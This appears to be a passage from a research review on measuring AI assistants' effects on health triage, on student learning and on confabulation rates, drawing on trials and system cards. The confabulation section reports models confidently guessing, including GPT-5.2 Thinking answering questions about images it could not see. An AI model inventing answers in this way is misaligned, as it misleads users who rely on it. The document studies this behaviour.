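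*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reported as its headline result that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The supplement gives more complete results, including those for four textbook emergencies that the 52% figure excludes. The table omits cases where the doctors accepted two answers.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
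|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department: asthma attack, diabetic ketoacidosis | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| Emergency department: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 100% | 0% | – |

The 52% figure comes from 33 misses in 64 answers about two patients. One had asthma and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Across all six emergencies tested, the rate is 17%, but six conditions are far too few for either figure to show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The test does suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises dramatic emergencies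 and can miss ones that are still developing.

Over-triage was just as common among the mildest cases. When the prompt gave only symptoms, with no test results or vital signs, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 95% of cases where the person could have stayed at home. But a single over-triage rate counts an unneeded appointment next month the same as an unneeded night in the emergency department.

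The prompts also told ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that people don't typically use it this way, according to iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format by giving the basic versions of the original cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate rose to 50% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's words and the models could answer freely. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter, it was 21%.

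The models scored worse when they could answer freely, but their answers were usually sensible. For ketoacidosis, they told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and counted it as a miss. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient had to check or report back.

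Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that a test that stops after one message can't score advice like that. Their results don't fully excuse ChatGPT Health, however. One version of the asthma case included blood gas and breathing measurements that, according to the guidelines, point to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 13 of 16 tries. With the original prompt, the six other models sent this patient to the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health was apparently running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may explain the difference. (The doctor who checked the replication's scoring doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at all, so some of the "errors" are disagreements between doctors.)

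Sumant Ranji, who directs a diagnosis programme at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients shouldn't currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. This is good advice for somebody who can phone a nurse instead. For somebody who would otherwise search the web, the Oxford trial supports only the advice about diagnosis, because searchers were better than chatbot users at naming the condition but no better at deciding where to seek care.

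### Better-prepared visits and people without a doctor

Assistants could also help people who are going to see a doctor anyway. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites polling suggesting that a quarter of American adults use AI for health advice, and that about six in ten of those use it to prepare for an appointment. Tan and colleagues, also at Google, built a chatbot that gathers the patient's history, explains what to expect and lists questions for the doctor. In a trial with 802 American adults, they compared it with a plain chatbot running on the same model.

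Users of the preparation chatbot were more likely than users of the plain one to feel prepared for their visit (73.8% vs. 57.0%) and confident about what to ask (81.4% vs. 67.1%). Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations without knowing the study's design also rated the preparation as comprehensive more often for the preparation chatbot (67.2% vs. 50.6%).

These differences are fairly large, but they show only the benefit of a better chatbot over a worse one, because the trial had no group that prepared with a search engine or did not prepare at all. Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey. The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so a patient feeling prepared is weak evidence that they were.

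*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with a more useful comparison. It randomly assigned hospital patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. Its main measures were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. Good results on these would show that visits improved, but not necessarily that patients' health did.

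The largest benefits probably go to people with poor access to care, because many of them would otherwise have no help. A woman with a fever who lives two hours from the nearest clinic and has no one to ask could gain a lot from an assistant that was only fairly good. Health was one of the main topics people in India and Brazil asked ChatGPT about in the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected.

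This argument is plausible but has very little direct evidence. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies that met its criteria. All four took place in high-income countries and tested tools that follow fixed rules, not language models. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that studies of whether people follow chatbots' health advice mostly measure what people intend to do, not whether they seek care. Trials in clinics for uninsured or low-income patients would help a great deal, especially if they lasted long enough to show who got better.

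### How many wasted trips is one missed emergency worth?

Doctors face the same trade-off between the two errors whenever they choose a test, and decision curve analysis, a standard method in medicine, gives them a way to put both on one scale:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *n* is the number of people, true positives are sick people who seek care, and false positives are well people who seek care. The threshold *p* is the lowest risk of serious illness at which a person would seek care. Suppose your *p* is 10%. If you went to hospital ten times at that risk, you would expect one useful trip and nine wasted ones. Because these trips are only just worthwhile to you, the benefit of the useful one must equal the combined harm of the nine wasted ones. Each wasted trip therefore counts for *p*/(1 − *p*) =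 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of a useful one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 people have worrying symptoms and 100 of them need urgent care. Everyone who uses an assistant does what it recommends. A cautious assistant sends 95 of the people who need urgent care to hospital, along with 400 of the 900 who don't. A relaxed assistant sends 75 who need it and 90 who don't. Without an assistant, 70 who need it and 150 who don't would go.

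| *p* | What one wasted trip counts as | Cautious assistant | Relaxed assistant | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 87 | 73 | 67 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 74 | 70 | 62 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 51 | 65 | 53 |
| 25% | 0.333 | −38 | 45 | 20 |

The scores are net benefit per 1,000 people, so a score of 74 is as good as getting 74 sick people to hospital with no wasted trips. The cautious assistant is better when *p* is below about 6%, and the relaxed one is better above that. At 2%, even sending all 1,000 people to hospital would score 82, more than the relaxed assistant.

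This "net benefit" score uses nobody going to hospital as its baseline, but in reality some people would go even without an assistant. The effect of having an assistant is therefore its score minus the score in the last column. The cautious assistant adds 12 points when *p* is 5% and takes away 3 when *p* is 10%, so the same advice, with the same errors, goes from helping to harming as *p* rises.

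The right *p* depends on the illness and on the person. Most people would go to hospital for a 2% chance of meningitis, but not for a 2% chance of a broken toe. Someone with a free hospital nearby has a lower *p* than someone who would lose a day's wages and face a bill. The woman two hours from a clinic may have a high *p*, so the cautious assistant could suit her badly even though she has the most to gain from a good assistant. Staff at a crowded hospital would also set *p* higher than patients do, since each visit makes other patients wait longer.

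Triage tests can't supply the numbers for this formula by themselves. Emergencies are far more common in them than in ordinary life, and they record the assistant's advice but not where the person went. The Oxford trial did record people's choices, but the symptoms were imaginary and came from ten hand-picked scenarios. To use the formula properly, researchers would need to follow a typical mix of people with real symptoms, some using an assistant and some not, and count the sick people who stayed at home and the well people who went to hospital.

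## Tutoring and learning

Students need to learn to find answers on their own, so researchers who study learning separate assisted performance (how well someone does a task with the assistant) from unaided ability (how well they do it without the assistant). About a tenth of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching. Good marks on homework done with ChatGPT don't show that this tutoring works, because they measure assisted performance.

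Homework produces both finished work and learning, and a student can gain in one while losing in the other. Suppose a student has 20 equations to solve. If an assistant solves them all, she hands in a perfect sheet but gets no practice. If she works alone, she may get six wrong, but she practises on all 20. If she gets stuck and the assistant points out that she dropped a minus sign, she may learn more than she would have alone.

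### A plain chatbot and a guarded one

The best-known school trial is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues. It covered 839 Turkish high-school maths students. Some practised with plain GPT-4, some with a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without help.

Students with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without AI, but did worse on the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Students with the guarded version scored 0.01 standard deviations below those without AI, which is practically no difference.

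Both versions ran on the same model, so the instructions probably explain the gap between them. The guarded tutor avoided the harm done by plain GPT-4, but it was no better than practising without AI.

### A gain with ordinary ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes got a more encouraging result from a chatbot with no special instructions. In spring 2025, they gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. About half of the students, chosen at random, could use AI, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-4o, while the rest could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Everyone then took a test, and came back about a week later for another test and essay, both times without help.

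The students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. Students with AI access were more likely to admit using forbidden help on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. On the test a week later, no student admitted cheating and no proctor saw any, so cheating is less likely to have affected that result.

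According to the paper's abstract, the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The table compares each group with the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Essay written with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 46 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| As both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
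| To do the work | 7 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

In the essay column, the students who only delegated to ChatGPT went from far ahead to slightly behind a week later. Those who both delegated and used it as a tutor ended up about level with those who used it only as a tutor. But the first group had only seven students, and none of the differences a week later is statistically significant. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed from the start.

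The estimate of how much of the gain lasts is also unstable. In their March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes estimated that about 110% of the gain on the first test remained after a week. Their estimate fell to 76% in the July draft and 54% in the October draft. All three drafts describe the same experiment, so most of the change must come from the analysis.

### Worse after a few minutes of help

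*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The researchers had loaded each fraction problem and its solution into the assistant, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

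| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group vs. control | Skipped: AI group vs. control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% vs. 74% | 20% vs. 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% vs. 77% | 10% vs. 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs. 89% | 8% vs. 1% |

The top row almost certainly exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI. When the researchers screened people with a pretest instead, the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems.

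In the pretest experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems when they later worked alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls' 77%. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, and the assistant is unlikely to have improved their fraction skills. More able or more motivated people probably chose to work without it, so some of the answer-seekers' low score may reflect lower ability or motivation rather than the effect of asking for answers.

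Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel harder. They didn't test this explanation directly. They also tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss in a skill people use at work. They had software developers learn an unfamiliar library of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which published the results on its own site, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, while the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The quiz gap was widest on finding errors in code, which developers need to do to catch an assistant's mistakes.

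*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that such losses can outlast the session. Two days after submitting their code, 41% of the 29 programming students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of it, compared with 4% of the 26 who had worked without AI. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes vs. 5.9), which may be why they remembered more.

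### Longer trials in schools

Trials that last for weeks come closer to how students use assistants, and two in low-income settings found gains. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classes. Teachers in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others taught as usual. On an unaided test at the end, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher (p = 0.029), although only 69% of their students had used the feature.

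Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes this gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. If that comes from dividing the gain by a normal year's progress, a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. Slow progress in ordinary lessons therefore contributes as much to the headline figure as Gemini does. Google, which sells Gemini, also helped run the trial, and the data aren't public, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. Still, this is better evidence than most because the researchers registered their plan in advance and randomised whole classes.

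The other trial involved 759 secondary students in Nigeria, who practised English in after-school sessions with a teacher and Microsoft Copilot. According to Contractor and Reyes' summary, these students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than students without AI on an unaided English test, and 0.21 higher on their school's regular exam. Some of the difference may be due to the teacher.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 experiments with students, compared with an average they cite of 0.29 for structured tutoring by humans. The 14 include the Turkish, Nigerian and Sierra Leonean experiments but not Contractor and Reyes's own. Liu and colleagues' experiments and Shen and Tamkin's are also left out because their participants weren't students. The three largest gains, between 0.52 and 0.86, came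 from studies with fewer than 200 people each. Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower.

### Why some students gain and others lose

The instructions given to the assistant explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same tool to learn rather than to get answers. This steering raised later scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. It didn't help in Munich, where students with a specially built programming tutor learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT, or in Nottingham, where written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores. Instructions also can't explain why an unmodified chatbot helped Middlebury students learn but hindered Turkish students.

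Differences in students' aims fit the results better. Contractor and Reyes told students that the task was to learn and that a test would follow, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct answer. Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee, told people that wrong answers carried no penalty, and gave them a tool that already had the solutions. At Middlebury, 61% of those who used AI used it purely as a tutor. In Liu and colleagues' pretest experiment, 61% of those offered AI mainly asked it for answers. This explanation is still an inference, because none of these trials randomly assigned people different aims.

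Study time probably matters just as much. Middlebury students spent the same time learning with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, they could have finished early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored the same. If a student learns less only because she stops sooner, she also gains free time, and a fair valuation should count both the lost learning and the time gained.

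The length of the trial explains less about whether a study found a gain or a loss, since single sessions produced both the gain at Middlebury and the losses in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

As with loneliness, the measured effect depends on what the AI is compared with. Liu and colleagues' controls practised every fraction problem themselves and saw the correct solution after each mistake, which is a fairly good lesson. In Sierra Leone, the comparison was an ordinary class where students were learning slowly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, compared supervised AI tutoring with human tutors and pre-written hints. This design can show whether AI tutoring is as good as other help, but not whether it is better than no help.

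### What a valuation of tutoring would need

To value assistants as tutors, researchers would need to know how much each way of using them changes unaided ability, how much of the change lasts, and how common each use is. The average effect is

$$\text{average effect} = \sum_m s_m \times E_m \times R_m$$

where *m* is a way of using the assistant, *s* is its share of students, *E* is its immediate effect on their unaided scores compared with what they would otherwise have done, and *R* is the fraction of that effect that remains when they need the skill.

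Suppose using an assistant as a tutor raises unaided scores by 0.20 standard deviations and delegating to it lowers them by 0.30. These effects are invented, but the shares in the table come from the experiments. Everyone who didn't mainly delegate counts as a tutor user, which favors the assistant.

| Share who delegate | Source of the share | Average if both effects last | Average if half the tutoring gain fades |
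|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Middlebury, as labelled by a research assistant | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| 24% | Middlebury, as labelled by a language model | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| 61% | Liu and colleagues' pretest experiment | −0.11 | −0.14 |

The average effect turns negative when more than 40% of students delegate, or more than 25% if half of the tutoring gain fades. The average for the Middlebury conversations is +0.16 or +0.08, depending only on who labelled them. Google says that students in Sierra Leone sought understanding instead of direct answers in over 90% of conversations, but they were in a classroom with a teacher, and students doing homework at night without one may behave quite differently.

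Even a reliable average would be in standard deviations of a test score, which can't be added to hours or dollars without putting a price on test-score gains. Students' own valuations are a poor substitute. The Middlebury students without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Most students at the college already used AI, so everyday experience hadn't corrected this belief.

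The harm from lost practice also depends on whether people will need the skill. Someone who has ChatGPT split restaurant bills and never learns how loses very little, since a phone is nearly always within reach. But Liu and colleagues reply that fractions are a step towards algebra, so a child who skips them may be unable to learn what comes next. The same lost practice could therefore do a 12-year-old serious harm without affecting a 50-year-old at all.

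Usage records can't fill these gaps. They show what people do with AI but not whether they become better at doing it alone, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records with separate tests of their ability, while randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback.

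## How often assistants confabulate in real use

A drug dose or historical date from an assistant is less useful if the assistant may have invented it, so weighing benefit against harm requires knowing roughly how often this happens. People use the term "hallucination rate" for several quantities, which can differ more than tenfold for the same assistant, though news stories usually quote a single figure.

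Suppose users ask an assistant two questions in each of 50 conversations. Its 100 replies contain 800 factual claims, 24 of them false. The false claims appear in 12 replies across 10 conversations, and six of those 12 replies contain a major error. In three other replies the assistant admits that it doesn't know, and it answers the remaining 85 questions correctly.

| What you count | Out of what | Rate |
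|---|---|---|
| False claims | All claims | 24 of 800 = 3% |
| Replies with a major error | All replies | 6 of 100 = 6% |
| Conversations with any error | All conversations | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| Wrong answers | Questions the assistant didn't answer correctly | 12 of 15 = 80% |

All four rates are accurate. The share of replies with a major error is probably the most useful for weighing harm, because people tend to act on a whole reply, and minor errors such as a slightly wrong date rarely matter.

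The rate in the bottom row is the easiest to misread. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses this definition and gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86%. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% and declined the rest, so it got about 37% of all the questions wrong (0.86 × 0.43). A model that answered 90% correctly could have the same 86% rate and get only about 9% wrong. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a deliberately hard question, not how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

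OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more extreme test of guessing, in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a whole number and nothing else, it answered 88.8% of the time, evidently because the format left no room to say "I can't see an image." Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, answered about 34% of the time with or without the strict format.

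### Ordinary ChatGPT traffic

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published a system card, which is a report on the model's safety tests. The card gives error rates for four models on ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing available. "Thinking" models and o3 work through a problem before replying, while GPT-5 main and GPT-4o reply straight away. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's other figures.

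| Model | False claims | Replies with a major error | False claims per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | about 34 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | about 63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | about 101 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | about 112 |

For GPT-5 thinking, the two percentages are nearly equal only by coincidence. A hundred of its replies contained around 34 false claims, but only about five of those replies contained a major error. Either most of the false claims were minor or they were concentrated in a few replies.

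OpenAI measured ordinary traffic again for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The figures below deserve some caution because they come from secondary reports. Aigazine gives the two rates with browsing. The rates without browsing are probably also shares of replies, and come from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post on stephenvantran.pages.dev that cites Mashable.

| Model | False claims, with browsing | Replies with a major error, with browsing | Hallucination rate without browsing |
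|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

If these figures are right, browsing roughly halves the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine reports a 30 to 40 percent improvement over earlier models, but OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 Thinking "on par with (or slightly better than)" its predecessors.

The August and December figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both, and between them the share of its claims that were false fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its replies with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, so the model may have changed a little, but a change in the prompts or the grading more likely explains why the two rates moved in opposite directions. Comparing GPT-5's 4.8% in August with GPT-5.2's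 5.8% in December would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that ChatGPT had got worse.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a confabulation rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. This rate is presumably per claim, since the share of replies with a major error was much higher overall. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being false, a tax answer with 20 claims has about a 15% chance of containing at least one error.

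### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6

OpenAI's more recent figures mostly compare one model with another on prompts from conversations where users had reported a factual error. OpenAI used such prompts for GPT-5.4 and in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, come from Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*.

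| Newer model | Compared with | False claims | Replies with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% fewer | 18% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23% better | 3% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | – | slightly fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | substantially fewer |

The entries for Sol and Astra repeat OpenAI's descriptions of factual errors in general. The "23% better" figure comes from OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct. Taken literally, this is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct (1 ÷ 1.23), so OpenAI may mean that 23% fewer were false.

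The GPT-5.5 row shows why the unit matters. OpenAI explains the gap between 23% and 3% by the newer model making more claims per reply. If each claim has the same chance *q* of being false, independently of the others, a reply with *k* claims contains an error with probability

$$\Pr(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If each reply makes ten claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of replies contain at least one error. Cutting the chance of error per claim by 23%, to 3.85%, lowers that share to 32% if replies stay the same length. If they grow to 13 claims, the share returns to 40%. The longer replies give users more correct information, which may make them better overall, but users encounter faulty replies as often as before.

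The reported conversations are also a biased test. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally accurate but fail on different questions. If users report 100 of the older model's failures, the newer model will get many of those questions right and look much better. Testing both models on the newer one's failures would make the older one look better. Some of the improvement in the table is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

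OpenAI acknowledges that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds two more deliberately hard sets, one of conversations full of factual questions and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Peters reports 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the second set. Hard prompts help engineers compare models because they produce enough errors to count. But GPT-5.5 Instant's default users can't use a percentage fall from an unknown starting rate to work out how often it errs on their own questions.

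For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tried to forecast faults in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used another model to look for problems such as fabricated facts. OpenAI calls the rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.6 Sol "very low", but says the grading model often raises false alarms in this category. The forecasts may also miss many confabulations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, which may show no sign of a problem when the model gets a date wrong.

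### Errors that people found

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people rather than a model check replies for errors. They used 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two replies, between members of the public and 25 models from April to August 2023. Three annotators checked half of the conversations, and one of them checked the rest. They found errors in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%).

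Only 157 of the 251 faulty replies (19.6% of all replies) contradicted known facts. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request. In one of these, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model instead described what the drug does, which is closer to a refusal than a confabulation. The 19.6% figure is therefore a better one to compare with OpenAI's, although it includes minor errors.

Errors tended to occur together in the same conversations. The totals imply that both replies were faulty in 88 conversations, compared with the 39 expected if each reply had an independent 31.4% chance of error. Some topics are harder (the error rate was 60% for both maths and questions about dates), and a model that starts with a mistake may build on it. Extrapolating from the error rate for single replies as if errors were independent would therefore overstate how many conversations contain an error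 and understate how many errors those conversations contain.

The 31.4% rate is weak evidence of how often current assistants confabulate. The models date from 2023, and many were probably weaker than ChatGPT was at the time. Ren and colleagues also left out stories and computer code, because correctness is hard to judge there, so their sample has a larger share of factual requests than real use does.

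*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is a newer and more specific test of answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated the answers. EBU (2025) mentions more than 3,000 answers, but its main percentages cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

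The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. An issue could be a missing source or too little context for a non-expert, so the 45% is not an error rate, though people often repeat it as one. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall figure, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined.

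The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Most people don't do this, and it gave the assistants more chances to misattribute something. The journalists may have marked strictly, because they were judging how assistants treated their employers' work, and the EBU and BBC want publishers to have more control over that work. Still, 20% is high for a fault that news readers would care about. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so they almost never avoided an error by not answering.

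The share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the later round. The EBU and BBC don't appear to have published a repeat in 2026, so this series doesn't show whether the newer models do better on news.

### How researchers turn replies into a rate

Researchers measure confabulation by sampling replies, usually splitting each one into claims, checking the claims, and ideally having people review those checks, and each step can affect the result.

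The measured rate of confabulation can vary several-fold depending on what is sampled. In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A test with more questions like the first would make the same assistants look far more reliable. Samples based on user reports omit every false claim that users believed. OpenAI's forecasts omit people who don't allow it to use their data, as well as conversations that include images. If those people ask harder questions, the forecasts are too low.

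Splitting a reply into claims also requires judgment. For example, the sentence "*Don Giovanni* opened in Prague in 1787, when Mozart was 35" has one error, because Mozart was 31. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim finds that 100% of its claims are false, while one who separates the place, the year and the age finds 33%. Finer splitting usually lowers the share of false claims, as does padding a reply with obvious truths. Neither should change the share of replies with a major error, but graders must then decide which errors are major.

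OpenAI uses a language model with web access to check the claims, since people couldn't check many thousands by hand. Web access helps with recent events, but a grader can rely on an inaccurate website or mark a true but obscure claim as false because it can't find a source. OpenAI also suspects that removing identifying details from conversations to protect privacy led its grader to wrongly flag claims in GPT-5.5's replies as fabricated.

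Ren and colleagues' data show how much the choice of grader can matter. They had six models look, without web access, for the errors their annotators found. The table covers four of the models, with counts calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Grader | Faulty replies found, of 251 | Good replies wrongly flagged | Error rate implied by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 43 | 14% |
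| Llama-3.3-70B | 115 | 87 | 25% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 162 | 94 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 181 | 155 | 42% |

The same 800 replies would have an error rate of anywhere from 14% to 42%, depending on which model graded them. Qwen's 32% nearly matches the annotators' 31.4%, but only because it wrongly flagged 94 replies and missed 89 faulty ones, which roughly cancel out. So a grader can get the overall rate right while misjudging a large share of individual replies. Combining several graders by majority vote didn't beat the best single one, which suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. These are fairly small models, and OpenAI's grader is presumably better.

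A grader's false alarms matter more as assistants improve. If *r* is the true share of faulty replies, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{measured rate} = r \times s + (1 - r) \times f$$

Suppose a grader catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If a model errs in 5% of its replies, the grader flags 5.9% of all replies. If a model errs in 1%, the grader flags 2.8%, and most of those flags are false alarms. The true error rate is four-fifths lower for the second model, but the measured rate is only about half as high. Low published rates could therefore be too high, unless the grader also misses many errors.

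Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. On the conversations that all three of Ren and colleagues' annotators checked, their agreement was 0.591 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With about 31% of replies faulty, that means two annotators disagreed on roughly 18% of replies, which is a lot compared with the rate they were measuring. All three had computing degrees, so they may also have struggled to check claims about medicine or law.

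### A rough daily count

To estimate how many faulty answers ChatGPT gives each day, you can multiply the number of messages by the share that ask for facts and the share of those answers that contain a major error:

$$\text{faulty answers per day} = \text{messages} \times \text{factual share} \times \text{error rate}$$

None of these is known well for late 2026, so the result can only be a range.

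| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2.6 billion | 3.0 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Share that ask for facts | 20% | 35% | 48% |
| Answers with a major error | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Faulty answers per day | about 16 million | about 63 million | about 200 million |

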